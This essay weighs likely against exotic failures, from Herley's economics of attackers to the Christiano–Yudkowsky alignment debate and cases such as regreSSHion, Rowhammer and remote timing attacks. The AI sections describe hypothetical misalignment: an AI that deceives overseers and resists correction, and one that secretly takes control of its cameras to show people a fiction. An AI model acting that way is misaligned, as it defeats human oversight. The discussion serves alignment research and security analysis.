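Signs this good are hard to find. Herley cites screening mammograms, which flag about 94 percent of cancers and about 6.5 percent of healthy women, so a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer. An attacker who used an equally good test on a million people, 100 of them viable, would pick out 94 viable victims and about 65,000 others. He would succeed about once in every 690 attacks, when he needed one in 20. Doctors also had decades and a great many known cases to develop their test,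 while an attacker who has never found a viable victim has no known cases to learn from.

An attacker can target only the people who look most promising, but then he misses most of the other viable targets. In one of Herley's illustrations, one target in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must succeed. With the test Herley assumes, the attacker would reach fewer than 1 percent of the viable targets.

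One of Herley's figures is about ten times too low. He states that if certain signs give a 90 percent chance of finding a viable target when one person in 100 is viable, they give only a 0.09 percent chance when one in 100,000 is. He has reduced the chance in proportion to the density of viable targets, which works only when both chances are small. When one person in 100 is viable, the odds are 99 to 1 against, so the signs must be 891 times as common among viable targets as among other people to make the odds 9 to 1 in favour. When one person in 100,000 is viable, the same signs give a chance of about 0.88 percent. The 0.09 percent figure also appears in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version in *Communications of the ACM*.

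His general argument still holds after the correction, because an attacker who needs one success in 20 would still lose money. But an attacker who needs only one in 150 would profit under the corrected figure, and a defender who relied on the published figure would have dismissed that attacker.

The density is often a guess as well. Herley's example of a threat people might neglect is shoulder surfing, which means spying on a screen or keyboard from nearby. He supposes that "perhaps" one device in 100,000 is worth attacking this way. If an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the signs used to pick targets would have to be 5,000 times as common among worthwhile devices as among all devices. His guess seems sensible for shoulder surfing, but he chose the number because it seemed safe. In the overnight conversation, Yudkowsky didn't want to rely on numbers chosen that way.

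### Turning access into money

Even an attacker who finds the right victim may earn little. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so a thief with a stolen password often needs a money mule. This person, often unwittingly, receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

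This part of the ranking can go out of date quickly. Herley gave ransomware one sentence, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups, and it has since become a large criminal business. An extortionist doesn't need to find a buyer for stolen files, because the owner will pay to get them back. A new way to collect money can change which technical weaknesses are dangerous, even if the weaknesses themselves stay the same.

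### Weak passwords that nobody exploits

An earlier paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, examines why so many careless people come to no harm. A survey they cite found that 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet the estimated share of people who lose control of an account each year was below 5 percent.

Security people often reason that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley accept this for an attacker who wants one particular person, since he will choose whichever attack has the best chance of success for its cost. A criminal who attacks a crowd chooses a single method and uses it on everyone. His expected profit from attack k on N people is

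(1 − Pr{SP}) × Σ Pr{eᵢ(k)} Gᵢ − C(N,k)

Here Pr{SP} is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud. The sum runs over all N people. For each person i, Pr{eᵢ(k)} is the chance of falling for the attack given their effort eᵢ(k) to resist it, and Gᵢ is the attacker's gain if it succeeds. The attacker earns less as people's total effort rises, so Florêncio and Herley describe the crowd's defence as a sum of efforts, although they note that extra effort by somebody who is already safe adds nothing.

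They work through the case of a person whose bank password is her dog's name, which makes her look like an easy target to anyone who knows it. Suppose that 1 percent of users choose such a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of users and the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If the account holds $100, he earns a hundredth of a cent per person tried. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they compete for the same few accounts, and each can expect a hundredth of that amount.

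The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the three percentages are independent, which was also the mistake in Amber's scheme with seven keys. Someone who publishes her dog's name may well be careless with her username too. If half of the people with a discoverable dog's name also had a discoverable username, the attacker would get into one account in 20,000. The attack might still not be worthwhile, but it would succeed 50 times as often as the original figure implies.

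In this model, a careless user is safe because other people are careful, or at least careless in different ways. If many people adopted the same habit, or if someone found a cheaper way to look up dogs' names, perhaps with AI tools, the attack could become profitable without any change in her own behaviour. Coral would presumably say that the user's safety depends on an assumption about strangers.

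The ranking can also change because defenders acted on it. An attack that isn't worth using today may be the best one left after they have dealt with everything above it. Florêncio and Herley mention an attack on chip and PIN, the European system in which a card's chip and a secret number together authorise a payment. The attack makes a shop's terminal act as if someone had typed the right number. They argue that criminals had little need of it while European shops still accepted American cards, which lacked this protection. *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes what happened after chip and PIN secured shops and cash machines in Britain. The banks had correctly predicted that some kinds of fraud would fall, but not how quickly criminals would change tactics. The criminals went on cloning British cards and withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks.

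### Mickens and the Mossad

James Mickens, then also a researcher at Microsoft, makes a similar complaint in his humorous essay *This World of Ours* (2014). He compares the threat model in a typical security paper to a soap opera script, full of conspiracies and villains with fantastic but oddly limited powers. He thinks real threat models are much simpler, because a person's adversary is either the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) or not the Mossad.

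His table lists three threats. He recommends strong passwords against a former partner who wants to publish someone's email. He also recommends them against organised criminals who want to send spam from the account, along with the common sense not to click on dubious advertisements. He suggests magical amulets against the Mossad, or faking one's own death and moving into a submarine, but says that neither will help.

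The serious complaint is about how researchers spend their time. Mickens jokes about work on controlling pacemakers with a garage door opener and a Pringles can, a danger to the few people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies who are electronics hobbyists. He would rather those researchers found a way for ordinary people to create strong, memorable passwords. Lamont Granquist, a commenter on Schneier's 2010 essay, described the same problem among his colleagues, who spent time on theoretical flaws while ignoring weak passwords that somebody might use to break in.

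Taken literally, though, Mickens's division has the same fault that Herley found in the traditional threat model. If simple measures stop ordinary criminals and nothing stops the Mossad, any security beyond those simple measures is wasted effort. But good security makes mass surveillance much more expensive, because the government can't send a burglar, as in Arbital's example, to every apartment in the country. This holds even if, as Mickens would point out, the burglar still gets the files of the one person the government most wants to watch.

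### Waiting for a demonstration

Many security researchers follow a simpler rule, which is that a flaw deserves attention only after somebody has shown it working, preferably in a product people use and at least in a toy program. The rule discourages people from seeking admiration for disasters they have only imagined, and it gives developers something definite to reproduce and fix. Some sceptics about AI risk want to apply the rule to the failures that safety researchers predict.

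A demonstration shows that an attack can succeed, but not that anyone will use it. Researchers at conferences demonstrate attacks like the pacemaker stunt that Mickens mocks, and the attack on chip and PIN also worked. Herley wants clear evidence that criminals are using an attack successfully before he gives it priority. He accepts that such judgements will sometimes come after the harm, and that defenders will make mistakes.

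The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence of safety than people sometimes assume. A web developer with a deadline may have good reason to think her site has a flaw she hasn't found, and also good reason to finish something else first, but that doesn't make the site safe. OpenBSD's developers fix bugs without waiting for a demonstration. In the overnight conversation, Yudkowsky was worried about a failure in a system that nobody had built yet. Researchers could demonstrate parts of that failure on a small scale, but demonstrating all of it would have meant causing the accident.

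### Where the profit condition stops binding

Herley limits his claims carefully, though people who only want permission to ignore exotic attacks might miss those limits. He calls the traditional threat model "appropriate in high-assurance settings", and he restricts his own to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers who know their victims, those motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled groups that pursue one target for a long time.

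Herley's paper describes an attack that the profit condition would not have predicted. Attackers spent several hours getting into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist, and then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he had been lucky, because they could have gone on to his bank account. Herley replies that this is almost certainly wrong, and that anyone trying to make money from such a break-in would have been disappointed. He may well be right about the bank account, but these attackers put hours of work into one victim and took no money from him.

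The condition also depends on the attacker's gain, not the victim's loss. Florêncio and Herley note that a vandal may gain far less than the victim loses, and set such cases aside. The two amounts can also differ widely when the attacker is a thief. A criminal who disables a hospital's computers might collect a small ransom while patients go without treatment. If defenders ranked attacks only by how well they paid, this one could rank below a fraud that earned more and hurt nobody badly. Herley proposes ranking attacks by their probable harm to the population, which would correct the order but require defenders to estimate harm as well as profit.

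This matters for the dispute over AI because people who want strict precautions usually point to the size of the possible loss. A very large loss doesn't by itself mean that Alice must block everything. Herley's condition stops applying when the attacker's gain is unlimited or the attacker's cost is zero, and a catastrophe for everyone else might bring a criminal no profit. But an accident can cause harm without anyone profiting, and so can an AI system that finds a harmful shortcut while searching for a high score. If the system is already running the search for some other purpose, one more attempt may add almost nothing to the cost.

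## The case for fixing the likelier AI failures first

Someone who can't rank AI failures by how much an attacker would profit from them can still rank them by how likely each is to ruin the whole project. The commenter under Arbital's article on the AI safety mindset does this and concludes that the exotic failures can be dealt with later.

The archived site doesn't show commenters' names, but this comment is almost certainly by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training an AI on people's ratings of its output). By December 2015 he was debating Yudkowsky there under his own name. In a related exchange under the article on the omnipotence test, another reader calls the doubter "Paul". The comment also compares AI safety with early cryptography, as Christiano did in 2021.

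### Failing because of X or failing because of Y

Christiano observes that people who recommend the security mindset are often implicitly claiming that the extra work is a smaller burden than the attacks it prevents. He thinks the AI case is different, because every existing approach to controlling advanced AI has serious problems. Some look like deal-breakers: a method might work only if AI development takes a particular and rather unlikely course, or it might make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run. Others trouble mainly people with the security mindset. Christiano worked on the deal-breakers (X) and said that MIRI's researchers were more interested in the other problems (Y). Time spent on one is time taken from the other, so the choice is between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y".

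Reducing a likely failure can help much more than eliminating an unlikely one. Suppose, for illustration, that a method has an 80 percent chance of failing because of X and, independently, a 10 percent chance of failing because of Y. It succeeds 18 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9). Eliminating Y raises this to 20 percent, while halving the risk from X raises it to 54 percent.

Christiano allows two kinds of argument for putting Y first. The first is that the project is doomed unless people take further measures against Y. This isn't enough by itself, because an unsolved X dooms the project too, and researchers could solve X and then turn to Y. So he also asks for a claim about how much the solution to Y depends on the solution to X. The second is that Y is much more likely than X, or much easier to fix. He thought nobody had really made either argument, and that most attempts relied on claims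 about fast takeoff that he found implausible.

So he proposed staying "relatively unconservative" about these concerns for the time being, and moving towards the security mindset once researchers began to understand which approaches could work. He guessed that a similar strategy would have suited the early days of cryptography, when the first task was to find ideas for a practical system of secure communication.

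He admits that the choice between X and Y is a simplification. The real argument was partly about whether a more conservative approach would inevitably reject every method his kind of research produced. If so, years of work on X might yield no usable methods.

### How much a safe method can cost

A toy model from Christiano (2015) helps explain why he treats a hundredfold cost as fatal. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies randomly, with a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that a project with a 5 percent handicap would still come out ahead about 48 percent of the time. This follows from

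P(win) = Φ(ln r / (√2 · ln 2))

where r is the project's typical productivity relative to its rival's (0.95 here) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He called a loss of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic. If a hundredfold running cost makes a project a hundred times less productive, r is 0.01 and the chance of winning falls to about one in a million.

The model assumes an unrestrained race. Christiano hoped that slight coordination between competitors would avoid the small loss, but persuading everyone to accept a hundredfold penalty would take much more coordination.

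He also distrusted estimates of how much effectiveness a safe method gives up. In the same thread he warned that people can easily argue that one approach is 10 percent as effective as another when the truth is 0.0001 percent. He preferred to require that safe methods approach the efficiency of the best alternative as systems become more sophisticated, unless this proved impossible.

### When one part of a system outgrows the rest

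In the comments on Arbital, Christiano raises a related objection to the omnipotence test. He points out that an AI system may have many interacting parts, and asks whether the test requires safety even if one part becomes omniscient while the others do not. The question matters for any design in which some parts check others, because a part that falls far behind the others can't check them.

He thinks this property would be nice to have but is "pretty ambitious", and he doubts that it is a big deal. He expects that AI systems will be designing new AI systems, and he doesn't expect massive differences in power to arise without the designing systems noticing. He anticipates the objection that if a large enough gap in power would cause a failure, nobody should trust the real gap to be small. He doesn't find this compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe.

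The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, is that the designer should have built the AI to detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or suspend itself. He asks what other mechanism would keep the system safe. A third reader suggests that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

Setting the threshold for this detector requires knowing how large a gap the system can tolerate, and Christiano thinks designers can know this. If they do, an alarm may be easy to add, and his own cost-benefit reasoning would favour adding one. Without that figure, nobody knows where to set the alarm, and his answer to the objection fails. His confidence also depends on the AI systems that are supposed to notice the gap, which help only if they report it.

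### Christiano's own worst-case method

By 2021, when he published *My research methodology*, Christiano was assuming the worst case in his own research. He was trying to prevent "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most possible techniques would prevent this depends on facts that researchers don't yet know, such as what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow. He wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out, so he rejected a proposal if he could tell any plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment.

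In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. If the AI understands the world better than they do, it might find a plan that secretly gains control of the cameras and shows people a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He still rejects the method, because nothing he knows about the world rules the story out.

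He does discard stories that contradict themselves. In a more exotic story, an AI models the world atom by atom and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. He noticed that this was impossible as told, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But a less detailed model built from concepts alien to humans would cause the same difficulty, so he kept the objection using that version of the story.

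His reasons for working this way are mostly practical. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave, so he can try ideas faster. He can also use simple, extreme cases, which are easier to reason about. And an algorithm that survives a wide range of cases has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what AI will look like. These reasons hold even if the failures are improbable, and they don't depend on Yudkowsky's view that an exotic failure reveals a general flaw.

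The method fits the cost-benefit argument better than it first appears to. Rejecting an algorithm on paper takes little effort, and Christiano expects the practical work to eventually take far more effort than the theory. He still cares about X, since he rejects an algorithm if it would be uncompetitive. But he now considers both X and Y from the beginning instead of leaving Y for later as the two-stage policy suggests.

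The essay also weakens his comparison with cryptography. He now says modern cryptography began with researchers telling stories about how someone learns something about a secret, and that they only gradually turned these stories into formal definitions. On this account, early cryptographers put off precise definitions but were already thinking about attackers.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survived every failure story he could tell at 25 to 50 percent. He also saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. A reader asked how his approach differed from the security mindset, which the reader took to require writing down an argument that a scheme will not fail, based on concrete and highly likely premises. Christiano replied that this was the same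 method carried further, and that he expected experiments to increasingly replace theory along the way.

### Shlegeris's six reasons

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes six reasons for assuming the worst. When he wrote it, he thought people were confusing these reasons, and he had just caught himself doing the same.

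His own mistake concerned training. A misaligned AI that is trying to get past its overseers will look for whatever they missed, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network in small steps to improve its score, not to make it dangerous. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous networks are among those it might reach. If half are dangerous, the chance of getting a safe one is a half, whereas an adversary choosing from the same set would pick a dangerous one every time.

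When someone calls a failure far-fetched, the right reply depends on how the failure would come about. If an adversary is searching for it, its rarity gives little protection. If training might merely stumble on it, the critic has raised a fair question about how often that would happen, and the two sides should debate it.

Shlegeris also mentions, at Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion, that people tend to plan too optimistically. His remaining reasons apply even if the assumed failure is unlikely. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, whether or not they believe it, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. One reader of the essay adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

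Another reason, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", applies when many strange things could each ruin a project. He doesn't think terrorists are very likely to infiltrate the workforce that labels an AI's training data, but he guesses that 100 other scenarios are about as plausible. If 100 independent scenarios each had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 percent. Someone who assessed each scenario separately and ignored any with a probability below one percent would dismiss all 100.

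The last reason concerns where work does most good. Suppose, as Shlegeris does, that the chance of success P is a logistic function of progress a minus difficulty h:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h))

A little extra progress then raises P, the probability of success, at the rate P(1 − P). This rate is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work raises P about 25 times as much when the odds are even. People who think success is likely should therefore prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and people who think disaster is likely should prepare for better ones.

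Christiano seems to be one of the optimists here. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he guessed that the danger of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. He thought complete failure would make it close to 100 percent worse. This argument therefore gives him a reason to study bad scenarios, but it would give someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky a reason to study hopeful ones.

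Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, separates when people should believe things will go badly from when they should concentrate on cases where things do. This distinction connects much of the essay, which a reviewer criticized as a list with no clear thread. Christiano's demand for evidence that Y is likelier than X is about belief. Murphyjitsu and the logistic argument can justify working on Y even if he is right that each failure of that kind is unlikely. The six reasons do not include Coral's claim that a strange failure deserves attention because it proves a designer's belief false.

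### Knowing when to switch

Christiano doesn't say in his comment what would show that the first stage was over. If researchers only needed an affordable method of steering AI, the stage ended once companies began training chatbots on human feedback. It has not clearly ended if the method must also keep working on systems that understand more than the people rating them, and the story about the cameras shows why human feedback alone might not. A team under commercial pressure could choose whichever reading suited it.

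Supporters of waiting expect the answer to become clearer over time. *AN 80*, an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, summarises conversations with four people, including Christiano and Shah. The four thought sudden jumps were relatively unlikely, expected more evidence about powerful AI to make the problem easier to solve, and were fairly optimistic that machine-learning researchers would try to fix it as that evidence came in.

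But Christiano has also given a reason to doubt that the evidence will force anyone to act. In a passage quoted in *AI risk intro 2*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. He argues that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it until it is too late. If he is right, good sales and satisfied customers are weak evidence about whether it is time to switch.

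In the comments on his 2021 essay, he also says much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the odds of success comes from thinking it much more likely that "winging it" will work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. If he is right, delay is less dangerous.

A developer could instead write down the trigger in advance. Christiano later led a push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Under such a policy, a company specifies which dangerous abilities in its models would require stricter protections. This makes it harder to quietly postpone the switch, provided the company measures the right abilities and keeps its promise.

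### Adding safety late

Waiting also assumes that people can add a conservative property to a system they designed without it. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, one participant doubted that developers had to build safety in from the ground up. He said that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. This supports delay only if somebody does that research in the meantime.

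Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to MIRI's dialogue, Coral says one adviser with little authority can't make a new operating system secure. She wants three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

Adding a security feature to an existing system can work well or backfire. Morris and Thompson could add password hashing to UNIX when it was already in use because checking a password is a small job, and the rest of the system doesn't depend on how it is done. Arbital describes how the makers of the Enigma cipher machine added a reflector in 1926 that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated but easier to break, because it could no longer encode any letter as itself.

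Some precautions proposed for AI resemble the password file. A team could probably add an allowlist to a finished system, or make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, though either change would make the system less useful. The AI's aims are harder to change late, because they come from the training that produced its abilities. *Useful does not mean secure*, a LessWrong discussion, describes Yudkowsky's approach as never building a powerful adversarial optimiser in any context. A team that finds it has already built one can't meet that standard by adding checks. It may have to abandon the training method and lose whatever it spent making that method affordable.

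## Which unlikely software attacks happened and which did not

Christiano wanted someone to show that the failures that worry security specialists are likely enough to deserve attention first. Nobody has much evidence of that kind about advanced AI. Computer security has more, because people in that field have called attacks impractical for decades, and others have then tried them. Some of those attacks worked, but criminals have also left alone some targets that looked easy.

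### One chance in ten thousand, repeated

An attack that nearly always fails can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), so the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and n. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries has a 0.01 percent chance on the first try, about 63 percent after 10,000 tries and about 95 percent after 30,000.

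A flaw in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to distant machines, lets an attacker take full control of the machine. If someone connects and doesn't log in within two minutes, a timer interrupts the server, whatever it is doing, and makes it run other code. Part of that code is unsafe to run in the middle of certain operations. To exploit this, the attacker has to get the interruption to fall in one of a few very short intervals. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) reports that hitting one took about 10,000 tries on average.

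The current server they tested accepts 100 such connections every two minutes, or 3,000 an hour, so 10,000 tries take a little over three hours. The attacker also has to guess where the machine has put part of its software in memory, and guesses right only half the time. This lowers p to one in 20,000 and raises the average time to between six and eight hours. By the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 4 hours and 40 minutes, and a 95 percent chance after about 20 hours.

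The researchers also attacked versions from 2005 and 2006, and each attack again needed about 10,000 tries. The 2005 server accepted ten connections every ten minutes, so the attack took about a week. The 2006 server accepted ten every two minutes, and the attack took one to two days. The odds of hitting the right moment were about the same in all three cases, but the newest server allowed fifty times as many tries per hour as the oldest, so the attack on it was roughly 25 times as fast, even with the extra guess about memory.

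The value of p rose as the researchers learned more. At first they never succeeded. Then they found a way to fit 24 vulnerable moments into each connection, and they got in after about a month. Later they used the server's responses to judge whether they had sent their last message too early or too late, which cut the average to a week. Anyone who had estimated p from the first failures would have put it far too low. A run of failures is evidence only about the method used so far, and even for that method, 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce such a run about 5 percent of the time.

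The formula also fails when the tries are not independent. Qualys's researchers succeeded only against 32-bit systems, on virtual machines with a fairly steady network connection. They started on 64-bit systems, where the memory layout is much harder to guess, but stopped to warn OpenSSH's developers when they saw a public bug report about the same code. If the method can't work on a particular 64-bit server, a million tries are no more likely to succeed than one. In a summary reproduced in *CVE-2024-6387* (2024) by RESF, the foundation behind Rocky Linux, OpenSSH's developers write that they believe a 64-bit attack is possible but has not been demonstrated, and that they expect the attacks to improve.

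An attacker who doesn't care which machine he controls can spread his tries over many of them. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) counts over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers exposed to the internet. If 1 percent of them were open to the attack at odds of one in 20,000, one try at each of those 140,000 servers would give about seven successes on average, and no administrator would see more than one unfinished login. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers improved their accuracy by trying the same server repeatedly. Even this many tries would never find Coral's bad kilobyte by chance.

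The history of the OpenSSH flaw supports Coral, however. Mark Dowd reported the original version in 2006, and as far as Qualys knows, nobody had ever exploited it. The developers fixed it, but in October 2020 someone revising the logging code accidentally removed a line the fix depended on. This did no harm on OpenBSD, because in 2001 its developers had written a safer version of the logging function that removed the dangerous behaviour itself.

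### Two flaws that people dismissed

The program that leaks a password one character at a time has a counterpart in real web servers. A server that offers encrypted connections holds a secret key, and under RSA, anyone who learns two large prime numbers can reconstruct that key. Researchers already knew how to extract such keys from smartcards by measuring how long the cards took to decrypt messages. Servers were generally believed to be safe from this attack because the many other programs running on them would blur the timings.

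Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical*, extracted a key from a server in another building on their campus, through three routers and several switches. The attack took about a million queries and two hours. Decryption time changes noticeably depending on whether the number sent to the server is just below or just above one of the key's primes. An attacker can therefore tell whether a guess is too high or too low, and find the prime one binary digit at a time. The prime has 512 binary digits, but a known algorithm can compute the second half from the first. The attacker therefore needs to find only 256 digits, at roughly 4,000 queries each, while blind guessing would mean searching about 10^77 possibilities.

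The noise people had relied on only slowed the attack. Averaging N measurements reduces random error by a factor of √N, so if the noise is ten times as large, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many queries. This could still make an attack impractical over a long and busy connection, and a test on one campus provides little evidence about such connections. But a defender who relies on noise has to know how many queries an attacker can make.

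Some developers had foreseen the attack. OpenSSL, the encryption library that Brumley and Boneh attacked, already included an optional defence, but common web server software did not switch it on. Mozilla's library defended against the attack properly, while many other libraries had no defence.

A similar dispute arose in 2014 over glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. One of its routines reserved one byte too few and wrote a single zero just past the end of its space. An attacker couldn't choose the value, and recent safeguards in glibc's memory management seemed to make such a small error harmless. Tavis Ormandy, of Google's Project Zero security team, reported in July that he thought the flaw was exploitable. A month later, he complained in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit* (Ormandy 2014) that people had largely dismissed the flaw and lowered its severity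 rating. So he published a working exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control of a machine running the Fedora version of Linux.

His colleague Chris Evans had done much of the work. Evans (2014) describes the work in nine steps and titles the fourth "Despair", because every approach he had considered seemed to end in a crash. He got further only when he noticed a second bug. The program he was attacking failed to release some memory after using it, which most programmers would consider untidy but harmless. By triggering this bug more than 15 million times, he could arrange the memory so that the stray zero did something useful. The finished exploit failed about one time in eight, but rerunning it took only a few seconds, and it would fail twice in a row about one time in 64.

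The same exploit would not have worked on Ubuntu, another version of Linux, but only by chance. The stray zero did damage only if the length of a directory name was odd, as it was on Fedora, and Ubuntu's happened to be even. A designer listing the assumptions behind Ubuntu's safety would hardly have thought to include the length of that name.

Evans wanted to stop people "quibbling" about whether a given bug is exploitable when they could be shipping the fix. OpenBSD's developers give much the same reason for fixing bugs without investigating them. Three years later, in scarybeastsecurity's *Further hardening glibc malloc against* (2017), he recalled that the scepticism had left him no choice but to write an exploit. He chose a 32-bit system, which made the task easier, and showed only that the attack could work. Three days after Ormandy published the exploit, Ubuntu's maintainers knew of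 no active exploits against Ubuntu but expected some soon, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-5119* (2014).

### Rowhammer inside and outside the laboratory

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks, so the machine has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading one row of memory over and over makes the charge in nearby rows leak faster. If enough drains before the next refresh, some bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to touch, and much of software security assumes this can't happen.

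Engineers at Intel saw such failures in 2012, according to *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026). Academic researchers published the effect in 2014, after flipping bits in 110 of 129 memory modules on special test equipment. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) then showed two ways to use it to gain privileges on a computer. They saw flipped bits on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, but warned that the sample was too small to be representative. They suspected that manufacturers had known about the effect for some time and had treated it as a reliability problem. Yet a 2003 paper had already explained how an attacker could use random bit flips to break out of a Java virtual machine, a program meant to confine untrusted code.

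One early repair slowed an attack but did not stop it. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in one laptop's memory in less than five minutes. They then updated the laptop's built-in software, which probably made it refresh the memory more often. At first they thought this had fixed the problem, but bits began to flip again after almost 40 minutes.

Later defences had similar trouble. Memory makers built chips designed to detect hammering and refresh the threatened rows, but researchers found access patterns that the chips missed. Error-correcting memory makes an attack harder, but its designers planned for random faults, and an attacker doesn't have to cause faults at random. Researchers bypassed it too, under specific conditions. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) reports that DDR5, the newest common type of memory, has considerably fewer blind spots, so an attacker has to track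 thousands of refresh operations precisely. The researchers did this, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that their attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest maker of such memory, and could take full control of a computer in under two minutes.

Cojocar and Leong of Intel conclude that security assumptions have a limited lifespan, which fits the laboratory record very well. But *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025), a review of 32 papers on how to carry out Rowhammer attacks, reports that there are no known cases outside academic research. It criticises the papers for using small samples and unrealistic scenarios and for overestimating attackers.

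A larger test suggests that ordinary computers are harder to attack than those in laboratories, though a determined attacker would still find many vulnerable ones. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) distributed automatic test software online and on thousands of USB sticks, which they handed out mostly at conferences and other events. Volunteers sent back 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. The software flipped bits in 126 of the 1,006 tests, or 12.5 percent, compared with 30 to 100 percent in most earlier laboratory studies. In more than half of the tests, it failed at the preliminary step of working out how the computer arranges its memory.

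The 12.5 percent figure could be too high, because the software used a memory setting that an attacker normally can't switch on without special privileges, and because flipping a bit is only the first part of an attack. It could also be too low, because almost all the available tools work mainly on Intel processors, and the team didn't have time to add the main tool for AMD processors. Heckel and colleagues consider 12.5 percent enough to make the method practical for criminals.

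Nobody seems to use Rowhammer, and by Herley's profit condition the most likely reason is that other attacks pay better. An attacker usually has to get code running on the victim's computer before using Rowhammer, and a criminal who can do that can often steal what he wants by simpler means. Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them, since a failed attempt might look like a crash caused by faulty memory.

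Daniel Gruss, a member of the FLIPPYRAM team, thinks the absence of attacks is no reason to leave such threats out of a threat model. In the slides for his talk *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, he points out that an adversary can attack the system in a way the model doesn't cover. He says people often leave out threats they know about because they want to ignore them. He would have them keep two lists, one of the threats they aim to stop and one of the threats they don't know how to handle. But he also counts the expense of security as a threat, so he doesn't seem to be asking defenders to block everything on either list.

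### The missing attacks on industrial controllers

Factories, utilities and large buildings use small computers to control pumps, motors and heating. Many of these controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the internet, without requiring a password. Security researchers warned about these controllers for nearly a decade, and some thought attackers might already be exploiting them. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas tried to explain why the large-scale attacks had not happened.

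Dodson and colleagues first checked that the targets were still online. Researchers had found about 8,000 controllers on the open internet in 2011 and 60,000 in 2016, and by the time of this study there were close to 100,000. The team followed more than 10,000 of them for up to four years, until March 2020. Most stayed connected at the same address and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update, so an attacker would have had years to study a target and prepare. Among controllers from two large manufacturers, Siemens and Allen-Bradley, under 2 percent were ever updated.

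Dodson and colleagues then looked for the attackers. A security company gave them a year of data, ending in March 2019, from 120 honeypots, which are decoys that record what intruders do to them, in 22 countries. The decoys received about 80,000 visits and about 1,000 attempts to change how the equipment behaved. Nine of those attempts used the controllers' own industrial protocols, and the rest came from variants of Mirai, a program that infects routers and webcams.

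The researchers also searched 70 million criminal forum posts spanning more than ten years and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. In one, a member claimed to work for a power company and offered physical access to its smart meters, but nobody seems to have offered to pay him. Finally, the researchers checked about 150,000 internet addresses a day that showed signs of Mirai and found no infected controllers.

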